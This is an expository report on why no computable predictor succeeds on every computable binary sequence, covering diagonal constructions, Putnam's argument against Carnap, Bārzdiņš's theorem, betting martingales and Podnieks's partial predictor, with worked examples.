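# Why no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence

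## What would it mean to predict every computable sequence?

Sequence prediction is the task of guessing the next term of a sequence from the terms already seen. In the simplest case, the sequence is an infinite string of 0s and 1s. The bits appear one at a time, and before each one, a predictor outputs a guess or a probability for its value. Philosophers and computer scientists use this setting to study learning from experience because it involves only a pattern, the part of it seen so far, and a rule for continuing.

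No rule can succeed on every sequence of bits, since any finite run can continue with a 0 or with a 1. The problem is more interesting if the sequences are limited to those that some computer program can generate, and the rule must itself be a program. Even then no rule succeeds on all of them, because for any predicting program there is another program on whose output it fails. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this result to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal logic of induction.

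### Programs and computable sequences

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without any judgement. The standard account comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). His machine has finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some of the symbols it prints are output, and the rest are rough notes that it may erase.

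A computable sequence is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that some program writes out bit by bit. Turing called a machine "circle-free" if it keeps producing bits forever and "circular" if it produces only finitely many, either because it stops or because it keeps running without printing another bit. These terms have fallen out of use, but the distinction is important later in this report.

Computable sequences include far more than the visibly regular ones. Two of Turing's examples are 010101... and 001011011101111..., in which longer and longer runs of 1s separate the 0s. Another computable sequence has a 1 in the first place, the tenth, the hundredth and so on, and 0s everywhere else. The binary digits of π are also computable, though a reader who did not know where they came from would struggle to find the pattern.

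Every program is a finite text, and one can list all finite texts in order, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The programs are therefore countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing numbered them explicitly. His four-state machine for 010101... has the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, and also others, because adding idle instructions changes the number but not the output. Since every computable sequence has at least one program, the computable sequences are countable too. The set of all infinite binary sequences is uncountable, so most of them have no program.

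### Predictors, total and partial

A predictor is a program that takes the bits seen so far and outputs a guess for the next one. A total predictor halts with a guess on every finite string. A program that always outputs 0 is total, and so is one that outputs whichever bit has been more common so far. A partial predictor may run forever on some strings. For example, a predictor could read the first bits of the data as the number of another program, run that program, and copy its next bit. If the other program never outputs that bit, the predictor runs forever.

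Partial predictors, which run forever on some strings, are worth including because those strings may never occur in the data being predicted, and because no general test separates total programs from partial ones. A missing guess is usually counted as wrong.

Some predictors output a probability that the next bit is 1 instead of guessing the bit. Such a predictor is computable if a program can calculate that probability to any desired accuracy. For both kinds of predictor, Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, assumes unlimited computing time, storage and data, so an impossibility proved in this setting does not depend on slow hardware or short samples.

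### Three standards of success

The strictest standard for guesses is that the errors stop. A predictor $p$ learns the sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if there is some point $m$ such that

$$p(x_1\ldots x_n)=x_{n+1}\quad\text{for all } n\ge m.$$

In words, the predictor makes only finitely many wrong or missing predictions. Nobody has to know $m$, and the data may not show when the predictor has made its last error.

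A weaker standard looks at the error rate. Write $F(n)$ for the number of wrong or missing predictions among the first $n$. The predictor weakly learns the sequence if $F(n)/n$ tends to zero. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, separates the two standards with the sequence that has 1s only at places 1, 10, 100 and so on. The predictor that always outputs 0 is wrong at each of those places, which makes seven errors in the first million bits and one more each time the length grows tenfold. Its errors never stop, yet their share vanishes. (Another predictor, one that keeps count of the places, makes no errors on this sequence at all.)

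For predictors that output probabilities, the natural standard is that the probability given to the correct next bit should converge to 1. This is at least as demanding as learning, because one can turn such a predictor into a total predictor that guesses bits, by computing the probability of a 1 to within a tenth and guessing 1 if the result is above one half. Once the probabilities are close enough to the truth, every guess is right. However, correct guesses don't guarantee that the probabilities converge. A predictor could give the correct bit a probability of 51 percent at every step, so that guessing the more probable bit would always be right even though the probabilities never approached 1.

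The first standard also explains why computable sequences are the right target. If a total computable predictor learns a sequence, a program can generate that sequence by storing its bits through the predictor's last error, then repeatedly running the predictor on the string so far and appending its guess. Conversely, if a sequence has a program, a predictor can count the bits it has seen, ignoring their values, and use the program to compute the next one. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) proves that the computable sequences are therefore exactly those that some total computable predictor learns. This result does not settle whether a single predictor could learn them all.

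### A learner that ignores computability

A predictor that does not have to be a program can succeed on every computable sequence. It uses a list of all the computable sequences, which exists because they are countable. At each step, it finds the first sequence on the list that agrees with all the data so far and guesses that sequence's next bit. This method is called learning by enumeration.

Take a list of only four:

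- A: 000000000...
- B: 010101010...
- C: 001011011..., Turing's second example
- D: 001001001...

Suppose that D is the true sequence.

| Place | Data so far | First sequence that fits | Guess | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 00 | A | 0 | 1 (error) |
| 4 | 001 | C | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0010 | C | 1 | 0 (error) |
| 6 | 00100 | D | 1 | 1 |

From the sixth bit on, the learner uses D and is always right, so it makes two errors in total. It eliminated B at the second bit, while it was still using A, so B caused no errors.

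The same reasoning applies to an infinite list. Each error eliminates the sequence that produced it. If the true sequence is at position $N$, at most $N-1$ others come before it, so the learner makes at most $N-1$ errors. The time of the last error has no comparable bound, because a false sequence may agree with the true one for a billion bits before differing from it.

The sequences can be put in any order, but the usual suggestion is to put simpler ones first, which requires a measure of simplicity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The program prints a finite string and then halts, or prints the bits of an infinite sequence forever. The sequence 010101... has a very short program. A million coin tosses followed by endless 0s will almost certainly need a program of about a million bits, because there is usually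 no much shorter way to specify the tosses than to list them.

Switching programming languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator from one language to another is itself a program of fixed length. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of length $n$ or less, so only finitely many sequences have complexity up to $n$, and every computable sequence has a finite position in the ordering. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but for now the learner may use it anyway.

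### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian learner keeps all the surviving hypotheses in play instead of betting on the first. It begins with a prior, an assignment of positive weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ to the hypotheses, adding up to 1. Its probability for the next bit is the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual hypotheses give. When the bit arrives, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability which that hypothesis had given to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1:

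$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i\,p_i(\text{observed bit})}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(\text{observed bit})}.$$

A hypothesis may be probabilistic, such as "each bit is an independent toss of a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7", in which case its weight changes gradually as bits are observed. If the hypothesis is a single definite sequence, it gives every bit a probability of 1 or 0, so its weight stays above zero only while the observed bits match that sequence.

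Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and D is again true. All four begin with 0, so the first bit changes nothing. The second bit, another 0, eliminates B, and the remaining weights become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The learner now gives probability 1/3 to the third bit being 1, whereas learning by enumeration guessed 0 and was wrong. The third bit is 1, which eliminates A and leaves C and D with weight 1/2 each. They agree on the fourth bit and disagree on the fifth, which eliminates C.

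On an infinite list, the true sequence may always have rivals left, but the probability assigned to the correct next bit still converges to 1. Let $w$ be the true sequence's starting weight, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. Since all the weights add up to 1, some finite group of rivals holds all but less than $\varepsilon w$ of the rivals' total weight. The data eventually rule out every rival in that group. From then on, the true sequence holds at least a share $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the remaining weight. Because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, this share converges to 1.

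So both methods meet their respective standards on every computable sequence, provided that somebody supplies the list.

### Why no program can supply the list

The obvious way to turn either method into a program requires a program that, given $k$ and $n$, outputs the $n$th bit of the $k$th sequence on a list of candidates. This is easy for the four sequences above, because a programmer can write all four into the learner, but no program can do it for a list that includes every computable sequence.

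Suppose a program could list every program that outputs bits forever, and no others. We could then define a new sequence whose $k$th bit is the opposite of the $k$th bit produced by the $k$th program on the list. This sequence is computable, because we can find each bit by running the corresponding program until it has produced $k$ bits, and every program on the list eventually does. Some program on the list must therefore produce the new sequence. But if that program is at position $k$, its output differs from the new sequence at the $k$th bit, so the list cannot exist. Applied to A, B, C and D, the same method takes the first bit of A, the second of B, the third of C and the fourth of D, which are 0, 1, 1, 0, and flips them to get 1001, which differs from the first four bits of each.

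Listing just one program for each computable sequence, instead of every program that computes it, would not help, because the proof only requires each sequence to appear at least once. This is consistent with the computable sequences being countable. A list of them exists as a mathematical object, but the argument shows that no program can write it.

Turing called the flipping argument "perfectly sound" but worried that readers might suspect a trick, so he gave a second proof without flipping. Suppose a tester could tell, for every program, whether it is circle-free. We could then build a machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, testing the program with each number. When it finds the $r$th circle-free program, it computes the $r$th bit of that program's output and prints it. If the tester works, this machine never gets stuck, so it is circle-free. It eventually reaches its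 own number, and the tester must report that it is circle-free. The machine must then compute a bit of its own output, but the only instructions for computing that bit are to reach its own number and compute that bit. It never finishes, which contradicts the tester's result.

The difficulty is in listing all the programs that generate infinite sequences and no others. A list of every program is easy to produce, but some of its entries are circular, meaning that they produce only finitely many bits. A learner working through the list will at some point wait for a program's next bit, with no general way to tell whether the program is stuck or slow. It is also possible to list a narrower class in which every program is certain to halt. Leshem does this with the primitive-recursive programs, roughly those in which every loop has a limit fixed before it starts. The flipped sequence is then computable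 but lies outside the class.

A program that learns by enumeration therefore cannot cover every computable sequence. This does not rule out a predictor that works without a list. To rule that out, we can use the same trick but flip the predictor's own guesses instead of the entries of a list.

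## How is a sequence built that defeats a given predictor?

Take any total predictor $p$. We can write a second program, the builder, that contains a copy of $p$ and follows these steps:

1. Run $p$ on the empty string and write the opposite of its guess.
2. Run $p$ on all the bits written so far and write the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

With $\lambda$ for the empty string, the builder's output is

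$$x_1=1-p(\lambda),\qquad x_{n+1}=1-p(x_1\ldots x_n).$$

This is the diagonal sequence of $p$. It is computable because $p$ halts on every initial segment, so the next bit can always be computed. $p$ is wrong about every bit because $x_{n+1}$ is defined as the bit that $p$ does not predict after $x_1\ldots x_n$. It therefore makes infinitely many errors and does not learn the sequence.

The builder runs its own copy of $p$ and doesn't need to react to a predictor that someone else is running. The program for $p$ determines every bit of the diagonal sequence, just as the definition of π determines every digit of π. The sequence is also not especially hard to compute. If the builder stores the bits it has written, each new bit takes one run of $p$ and one flip. The builder's program is only slightly longer than the predictor's, which limits how short a powerful predictor can be.

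A programmer might try to make $p$ succeed by having it run the builder and output the builder's next bit. But to find that bit, the builder must run $p$ on the string $p$ is already processing, which starts the builder again, and so on without end. The modified $p$ never halts on this string, so it is no longer total. Turing's machine got stuck in the same way when it reached its own number.

### A simple predictor and its repair

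For example, the majority rule guesses whichever bit has been more common so far and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Before the first bit there is a tie, so the rule guesses 0 and the builder writes 1. Now 1 is in the majority, so the rule guesses 1 and the builder writes 0. This restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The diagonal sequence is 101010..., a pattern that is easy to continue.

Adding a special case to the majority rule gives a predictor that guesses the next bit of 1010... as long as the data fit that pattern, and uses the majority rule otherwise. This predictor learns 1010... as well as everything the majority rule learns, but it is also total, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own.

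| Place | Majority rule's guess | Its diagonal sequence | Patched predictor's guess | Its diagonal sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The patched predictor first guesses 1, so the builder writes 0. The data no longer fit 1010..., so the predictor uses the majority rule from then on. Its diagonal sequence is 0110101010..., which is 1010... again from the third bit onward. Adding a second special case for this sequence would produce a third total predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

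Automating the repairs doesn't help either. If a predictor revises its own rules after each error, the whole procedure, including the revisions, is still one program that assigns a guess to every finite string, and the builder can run it like any other. Sterkenburg makes this point about Bayesian methods that add new hypotheses when their old ones do badly. If the instructions for adding hypotheses are complete, the method has a fixed prediction for every possible string of data, however much it seems to change.

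### Each predictor has its own defeating sequence

The builder needs to know which predictor it is working against. The theorem therefore has the form

$$\text{for every total predictor } p \text{ there is a computable } x \text{ with } p(x_1\ldots x_n)\ne x_{n+1} \text{ for all } n.$$

It does not say that some computable sequence defeats every predictor, and in fact none does. A predictor that contains a sequence's own program is always right about that sequence, so it is also true that

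$$\text{for every computable } x \text{ there is a total predictor } p \text{ with } p(x_1\ldots x_n)=x_{n+1} \text{ for all } n.$$

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but a different computable predictor, chosen for that sequence, can still succeed on it. For example, the majority rule, which guesses the more common bit so far and 0 on a tie, is wrong about every bit of 1010..., while a predictor made for that sequence is right about every bit.

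If we drop the requirement that the sequence be computable, a single sequence can defeat all the computable predictors. In the construction Sterkenburg describes, we list all the total predictors and choose each bit to make one of them wrong, taking them in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. They cannot all be wrong about the same bit, because some guess 0 and others guess 1, but every predictor comes up infinitely often and so makes infinitely many errors. No program can generate this sequence, since a predictor that ran such a program would make no errors. No program can write the list of total predictors either, since we could use it to generate the sequence.

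### Predictors that output probabilities

A predictor may give a probability for the next bit instead of a definite guess. The builder then computes the probability of a 1 and writes a bit whose probability is at most one half. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so that probability cannot converge to 1.

Log loss is the usual measure of such a predictor's error. If the predictor gave probability $r$ to the bit that occurred, its loss at that step is $-\log_2 r$ bits. The loss is 0 when $r = 1$, one bit when $r = 1/2$, and larger for smaller $r$. On the sequence just described, the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, and so at least $n$ bits over the first $n$ steps. A predictor that contains the program that generates the sequence gives every correct bit probability 1 and loses nothing. The difference between their losses therefore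 grows without bound, as Sterkenburg notes.

Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being 1 after $n$ bits containing $k$ 1s. If the builder writes 1 whenever the two bits are equally probable, the result is again 1010.... The rule gives the first four bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, for a total loss of about 4.9 bits. A predictor that always assigned each bit probability 1/2 would have lost 4 bits.

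Guessing partly at random does not help the predictor. Legg points out that the builder can estimate the probability of each guess by simulation, without knowing how the random choices will come out. If the builder always writes the less likely guess, the predictor's chance of being right never rises significantly above one half.

The builder uses an estimate because a program that can calculate a probability to any desired accuracy cannot always compare it with one half. If the true value is exactly one half, the builder could calculate 0.5000 to a thousand decimal places without ruling out a difference in the next place, and it could go on calculating forever.

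For some predictors this makes the exact version of the construction impossible. Number all the programs, and let a predictor ignore its data and set the probability of a 1 at place $n$ by running program $n$ on the input $n$:

- If the program halts after $s$ steps with output 1, the probability is $\tfrac12+2^{-s-1}$.
- If it halts after $s$ steps with output 0, the probability is $\tfrac12-2^{-s-1}$.
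- Otherwise the probability is exactly $\tfrac12$.

We can compute each of these probabilities to within $2^{-m}$ by running the program for $m$ steps and answering one half if it has not yet halted. Suppose that every bit of some computable sequence had probability at most one half. Then some program $k$ would output the $n$th bit of the sequence when given $n$. If program $k$ outputs 1 on input $k$, then 1 has probability above one half at place $k$, so the $k$th bit must be 0. If it outputs 0, the $k$th bit must be 1. Either way, the program outputs the wrong $k$th bit, so no such computable sequence exists.

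To fix this, the builder allows a small error. It calculates the probability of a 1 to within some tolerance $\delta$, then writes 0 if the calculated value is above one half and 1 otherwise. This always takes finitely many steps, and the predictor's exact probability for the bit written is at most $\tfrac12+\delta$. A tolerance of one tenth keeps the probability of the correct bit at or below 0.6, which already rules out convergence to 1. The builder can also keep nearly all of the log loss by reducing the tolerance as it goes. With $\delta_n=\varepsilon 2^{-n}/3$ at step $n$, the predictor's total loss after $n$ steps is more than $n-\varepsilon$, for any small $\varepsilon$ chosen at the start.

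### The gambler's version

The same result holds for betting strategies. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each bit before it appears, at even odds, so that a winning stake doubles and a losing stake disappears. A betting strategy is a rule that decides, from the bits so far, how much to stake and on which bit. Let $m(\sigma)$ be the gambler's capital after the string $\sigma$. Because the odds are even, a gambler who would gain some amount if the next bit is 1 would lose the same amount if it is 0, and vice versa. The present capital is therefore the average of the two possible next values:

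$$m(\sigma)=\tfrac12\big(m(\sigma0)+m(\sigma1)\big).$$

Belot calls such a function a martingale, the standard name, and says it succeeds on a sequence if the capital grows without limit.

The gambler's current capital is the average of its two possible next values, so at every step at least one of the two bits leaves the gambler no richer. The builder writes that bit. The capital therefore never rises above the initial unit, and the strategy does not succeed. If a program can output the strategy's values exactly as fractions, the builder can compare them exactly. If the program can only approximate them, the builder again allows a small error at each step and keeps the sum of the errors below $\varepsilon$, so the capital always stays below $1+\varepsilon$. A gambler who had the sequence's own program could stake everything on the correct bit every time and have $2^n$ units after $n$ bits.

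A predictor's log loss determines how much money a gambler would have after betting with its probabilities. Suppose the gambler starts with one unit and, at each step, divides all the capital between the two bits in proportion to those probabilities, at even odds. If the predictor gave the correct bit probability $r$, the capital is multiplied by $2r$. After $n$ bits with a total log loss of $L$, the capital is $2^{n-L}$, so a gambler whose predictor loses at least one bit per step never makes a profit. With Laplace's rule on 1010..., the capital is 16/30, or about 0.53, after four bits.

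### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Putnam used the argument against Carnap's project of building an inductive logic. Carnap wanted a function, fixed by logic, that would assign a probability to any hypothesis, given any evidence. This probability was the hypothesis's degree of confirmation, and one of its main uses was to predict the next case from the cases already observed. In a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's work, Putnam claimed to prove that no such function could do what good scientists do.

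Putnam imagined a series of individuals in a fixed order, each of which has or lacks some property. Writing 1 for "has it" and 0 for "lacks it" turns the series into a sequence of bits. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the two conditions that Putnam placed on a confirmation function. Restated for bits, they are roughly as follows:

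- **Convergence.** If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability given to the pattern's next bit must eventually rise above one half and stay there.
- **Effectiveness.** After any string of data, a program must be able to find a number $s$ such that, if the next $s$ bits are all 1s, the function then gives a further 1 a probability above one half.

Putnam defended the first condition by arguing that scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a reconstruction of their reasoning should detect it too. He considered the second condition the minimum required for the function to be usable as a method. Later authors usually replace this second condition with the stronger and simpler requirement that the function be computable, which leads to the construction described above.

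Putnam's own construction uses runs of 1s. It starts with enough 1s that the function gives another 1 a probability above one half, then adds a 0. It then adds enough 1s to bring that probability above one half again, followed by another 0, and so on. The result has the form 1...101...101...10.... A program can generate this sequence because the second condition guarantees that each search for enough 1s ends. But each 0 comes when the function gives a 1 a probability above one half, so the probability given to the correct bit falls below one half infinitely often, and the first condition fails.

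Putnam's construction gives exactly the same sequence as the simple construction with ties resolved in favour of 1, provided that a program can compare the function's values with one half and always stops at the first suitable run. The sequences can differ when a program can only approximate the probabilities from below, with estimates that rise toward the true value but may take arbitrarily long to pass one half. The program might then miss the first suitable run and stop at a later one, and the function may correctly predict some of the 1s in between. Putnam's construction therefore guarantees fewer errors, but it also applies to functions that are not fully computable, which makes it relevant to the universal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

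No partial predictor learns every computable sequence either. The simple builder could get stuck waiting for a partial predictor's guess, but searching for a continuation on which the predictor does output a guess also solves this problem. Belot gives a proof that uses such a search, for a result he credits to Podnieks. After any string, the builder tries all possible continuations in parallel until the predictor outputs a guess on one of them. It then writes that continuation, followed by the opposite of the guess. If every search ends, the result is a computable sequence on which the predictor makes infinitely many errors. If some search never ends, the predictor has no guess for any continuation of the string reached so far, so it fails on that string followed by endless 0s, which is also computable.

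In a radio address published the same year, Putnam described the target of his proof as "a 'cleverest possible' learning machine". He thought scientists could do better by following what he called the method of hypothesis. This is learning by enumeration, applied to the hypotheses people have proposed, and it succeeds if someone ever proposes the true one.

Sterkenburg argues that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the method as a whole is a computable predictor and has a diagonal sequence. If the hypotheses come from a source that no program could replace, such as an incomputable kind of human creativity, then a Bayesian could draw on the same source when choosing a prior. So either science will miss some computable patterns, or the way scientists invent hypotheses is incomputable. The proof doesn't establish which is true, and Putnam assumes in his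 first condition that scientists would find every such pattern.

Carnap accepted that the two conditions were incompatible. He found the effectiveness condition fairly plausible and gave up convergence. To Putnam's example of a law under which exactly the prime-numbered places have a certain colour, he replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He was willing to require success only on what he called laws of finite span, in which each bit depends on a fixed number of the bits just before it. A rule such as Laplace's, which only counts 0s and 1s, does not meet even this requirement, because it fails on 1010..., where each bit depends on the one before.

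But it does avoid the contradiction when the laws are deterministic. There are only finitely many blocks of a given length, so a sequence that follows such a law must eventually return to an earlier block and repeat from there. A program can list all the sequences that eventually repeat, so a total predictor can learn every one of them by enumeration. That predictor's diagonal sequence is computable but never settles into a repeating pattern.

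## Which weaker goals can a computable predictor reach?

A total predictor can learn every sequence that eventually repeats because a program can list those sequences. In 1972 Jānis Bārzdiņš proved that total predictors can learn only sets of sequences that are contained in such a list. Predictors that may run forever on some strings can do more. One of them has an error rate that tends to zero on every computable sequence, although it may never stop making errors.

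### Total predictors and lists

A family of sequences is computably listed if one program, given $k$ and $n$, outputs the $n$th bit of the $k$th sequence. By Bārzdiņš's theorem, some total predictor learns every sequence in a class if and only if the class lies inside a computably listed family. Belot gives a short proof of both directions.

Suppose a total predictor $p$ learns every sequence in the class. For each finite string $\sigma$, let $S_\sigma$ be the sequence that begins with $\sigma$ and continues with $p$'s guesses. Each $S_\sigma$ is infinite because $p$ always halts. A program can list the finite strings, so the sequences $S_\sigma$ form a computably listed family. This family contains every sequence $p$ learns, because if $\sigma$ is the part of such a sequence through $p$'s last error, the sequence is $S_\sigma$. For example, if $p$ always guesses 0, the family consists of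 the sequences that are all 0s from some point on.

Suppose the class lies inside a computably listed family $S_1, S_2, \ldots$. A predictor can alternate this list with all the sequences that consist of a finite string followed by endless 0s, then use learning by enumeration, which guesses the next bit of the first listed sequence that fits the data. At least one of the added sequences fits any data, so every search ends and the predictor is total. Without them, the search would never end on data that no $S_i$ fits. The true sequence has a finite position on the combined list, so the predictor eventually stops making errors.

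*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) reports another version of the theorem that replaces the list with a time limit. A total predictor can learn a class exactly when there is a computable function $g$ such that every sequence in the class has a program that computes its $n$th bit within $g(n)$ steps for all but finitely many $n$.

A list and a time limit are equivalent. Given a list, let $g(n)$ be the longest time that the listing program needs for the $n$th bit of any of the first $n$ sequences. The $k$th sequence then stays within the limit from its $k$th bit onward. Given a time limit $g$, we can list a sequence for every pair of a program and a number $c$. To get the $n$th bit, we run the program for $g(n)+c$ steps and write 0 if it has not finished. A large enough $c$ covers the finitely many bits on which a program exceeds the limit.

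A single total predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit takes at most $2^n$ steps to compute, which includes every pattern that anyone is likely to check by computer. Without such a limit, no total predictor can learn every computable sequence.

Learning by enumeration may make $N-1$ errors on the $N$th sequence, and voting can reduce this number. If there are only $N$ candidates, a predictor can guess the bit that most of the remaining candidates give. Each error then eliminates at least half of them, so the predictor makes at most $\log_2 N$ errors. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, credits Bārzdiņš and Freivalds with a strategy for infinite lists that makes at most $\log_2 n$ errors on the $n$th sequence. He also proves that strategies that make so few errors can need on the order of $2^{2^{cm}}$ steps to compute the $m$th prediction, for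 some constant $c$.

In Bārzdiņš's theorem, the true sequence is fixed in advance. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) instead lets an adversary choose the bits along the way, as long as the bits so far always fit some member of the class. A total predictor can then succeed exactly when some computably listed family contains every sequence whose initial segments each begin some member of the class.

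Letting an adversary choose each bit after seeing the guess can make prediction much harder. A program can list the sequences with finitely many 1s, so a total predictor can learn any of them if the sequence is fixed in advance. But every finite string is the beginning of such a sequence, so an adversary who only has to keep each finite string consistent with one of them can write the opposite of each guess forever.

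### Beating chance

Weak learning only requires the share of failures to tend to zero, which makes it strictly easier than learning for total predictors. The predictor that always guesses 1 weakly learns every computable sequence in which the share of 0s tends to zero, but no total predictor learns all of these sequences.

The proof in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* uses runs of 1s, like Putnam's. The builder makes the $j$th run longer than $2^j$ and extends it until the predictor guesses another 1, then writes a 0. If some run never ends, the predictor keeps failing on a sequence that is all 1s from some point on, which is in the class. If every run ends, the predictor is wrong at every 0, and the 0s are rare enough that this sequence is also in the class.

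A still weaker goal is to beat chance, meaning that the share of wrong or missing predictions eventually stays below some fixed number less than one half. No total predictor does this on every computable sequence, since it is wrong about every bit of its own diagonal sequence. Counting these failures does not show whether they are rare, because a total predictor succeeds on infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many. Every finite string begins sequences of both kinds.

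The Banach-Mazur game gives a finer way to compare the two. Two players write an infinite sequence together by taking turns adding a string of one or more bits, starting with Player 1. Player 1 wins if the sequence belongs to a given class of computable sequences. The class is effectively meagre, and in this sense easy to avoid, if a program can play for Player 2 and win whatever strings Player 1 adds, however long they are.

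Every computably listed family is effectively meagre, because in round $k$ Player 2 can add a single bit that differs from the $k$th sequence at that place. The class of all computable sequences is not effectively meagre, because if Player 1 adds a 0 in every round and a program chooses Player 2's moves, the resulting sequence is computable and Player 1 wins. The union of two effectively meagre classes is also effectively meagre, so two such classes cannot cover all the computable sequences.

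Belot credits Lance Fortnow and colleagues with proving in 1998 that the sequences a total predictor learns form an effectively meagre class. He extended this from learning to beating chance. Player 2's program runs the predictor and keeps adding the bit the predictor does not guess, until the predictor's success rate falls below one third. If Player 1 has added 100 bits and the predictor was right about all of them, 201 more bits are enough. This happens in every round, so the share of failures rises above two thirds infinitely often and the predictor does not beat chance.

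A class that is small in this sense can still be highly probable. Player 2 could just as well push the success rate below 1 percent, so the sequences on which a total predictor is right at least 1 percent of the time also form an effectively meagre class. But if the bits came from tosses of a fair coin, any total predictor would almost certainly be right about half of the time.

Belot notes that his result also holds for a kind of smallness based on betting, which is closer to probability. A class is small in this sense if a single betting strategy with exactly computable values makes unlimited money on every sequence in it. A gambler can turn a predictor into such a strategy by splitting one unit of money into accounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with account $j$ always staking a fraction $2^{-j}$ of its current balance on the predictor's guess. If the predictor beats chance, the accounts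 with small enough stakes grow without limit.

### A partial predictor that weakly learns everything

Podnieks (1974), in *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1*, compares goals that require guesses to be right from some point on with goals that only require them to be right with some frequency. For partial predictors the difference turns out to be decisive. No partial predictor learns every computable sequence, as Podnieks showed in 1974, but in 1975 he showed that one of them weakly learns them all. Belot describes how it works. Given a string of $n$ bits, the predictor does the following:

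1. It takes all the programs numbered up to $\log_2 n$.
2. It runs them in parallel, a step at a time, to get their first $n+1$ bits.
3. As soon as one program has produced the $n$ bits seen so far and one more, it guesses that further bit.
4. If no program ever does so, it runs forever.

Suppose program $N$ generates the true sequence. Once the data contain $2^N$ bits, program $N$ is among the candidates, so the search always ends and the predictor always makes a guess. Some of these guesses may be wrong, but each wrong guess eliminates the program that produced it, because the next bit contradicts that program's output. The predictor uses at most $\log_2 n$ programs on the first $n$ bits, so the number of wrong or missing predictions satisfies

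$$F(n)\le 2^N+\log_2 n.$$

Since $N$ is fixed, $F(n)/n$ tends to zero. If $N=10$, there are at most 1,043 failures in the first million bits, or about 0.1 percent. But if $N=100$, the bound is more than $10^{30}$, and in Turing's numbering even his program for 010101... has a 47-digit number. The theorem therefore guarantees success in the limit, but it usually gives no useful bound on failures for any amount of data that could exist.

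The errors may never stop because the predictor keeps adding candidate programs. Program 57, for example, might reproduce the first $2^{57}$ bits correctly and then output a wrong next bit before the true program outputs the right one. Always choosing the lowest-numbered program would avoid this, but the predictor could then wait forever for a program that never produces its next bit.

The diagonal construction does not refute this theorem, because the builder needs a guess before it can write the opposite bit. With no data there are no candidate programs, so this predictor makes no guess on the empty string and the builder never writes its first bit. We could add default guesses for short strings, but the builder would still get stuck later. It makes every guess wrong, and each wrong guess beyond the defaults eliminates a program. At most $\log_2 n$ programs are available for $n$ bits, so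 the builder soon reaches a string on which the predictor runs forever, and it never completes the opposite sequence.

A builder that searches for continuations on which the predictor makes a guess can still force infinitely many errors, so this predictor does not learn every computable sequence. But the errors must be rare, because the $k$th wrong guess requires $k$ different programs and so cannot come before the data contain $2^k$ bits.

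A time limit would weaken the predictor. If it guessed 0 whenever its search took too long, it would be total, so it would have a diagonal sequence and could beat chance only on an effectively meagre class. The theorem requires the predictor to search for as long as necessary. The theorem also treats each string separately, so a predictor that runs forever on one string can still predict the next bit. In practice, a user would have to start the new computation while the old one was still running, without knowing whether the old one would finish.

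Learning by enumeration from a computable list cannot beat chance on every computable sequence, even if it is allowed to run forever on some strings. If no listed sequence fits the data, none will fit any longer string that begins with the same data, so the learner never guesses again. To succeed, it would therefore have to be total, meaning that it guesses on every string, and no total predictor can beat chance on every computable sequence. Podnieks's predictor avoids this problem because it searches through all programs, including those that produce only finitely many bits.

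### Sequences that contain their own program number

Partial predictors can also learn classes that no total predictor can. A sequence is self-describing if it begins with $k$ 0s and a 1, and program number $k$ generates the whole sequence. To learn all such sequences, a predictor can guess 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s before it to find $k$, and then run program $k$ to predict the remaining bits. It makes one error, at the first 1. On other data it may run forever, because program $k$ may never output another bit.

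Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that self-describing sequences exist, which is not obvious because the program has to produce its own number. The theorem implies that for any computably listed sequences $S_1, S_2, \ldots$, program $k$ generates $S_k$ for some $k$.

No total predictor can even beat chance on every self-describing sequence. For any total predictor $p$, suppose $S_k$ starts with $k$ 0s and a 1, and each later bit is the opposite of $p$'s guess. For some $k$, program $k$ generates $S_k$, so $S_k$ is self-describing, and $p$ is wrong about every bit after the first 1.

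The class is not effectively meagre either. Suppose a program plays for Player 2 in the Banach-Mazur game, and Player 1 adds $k$ zeros and then a 1 in every round. The resulting sequence depends on $k$, and by the recursion theorem it is self-describing for some $k$, so Player 1 wins with that $k$.

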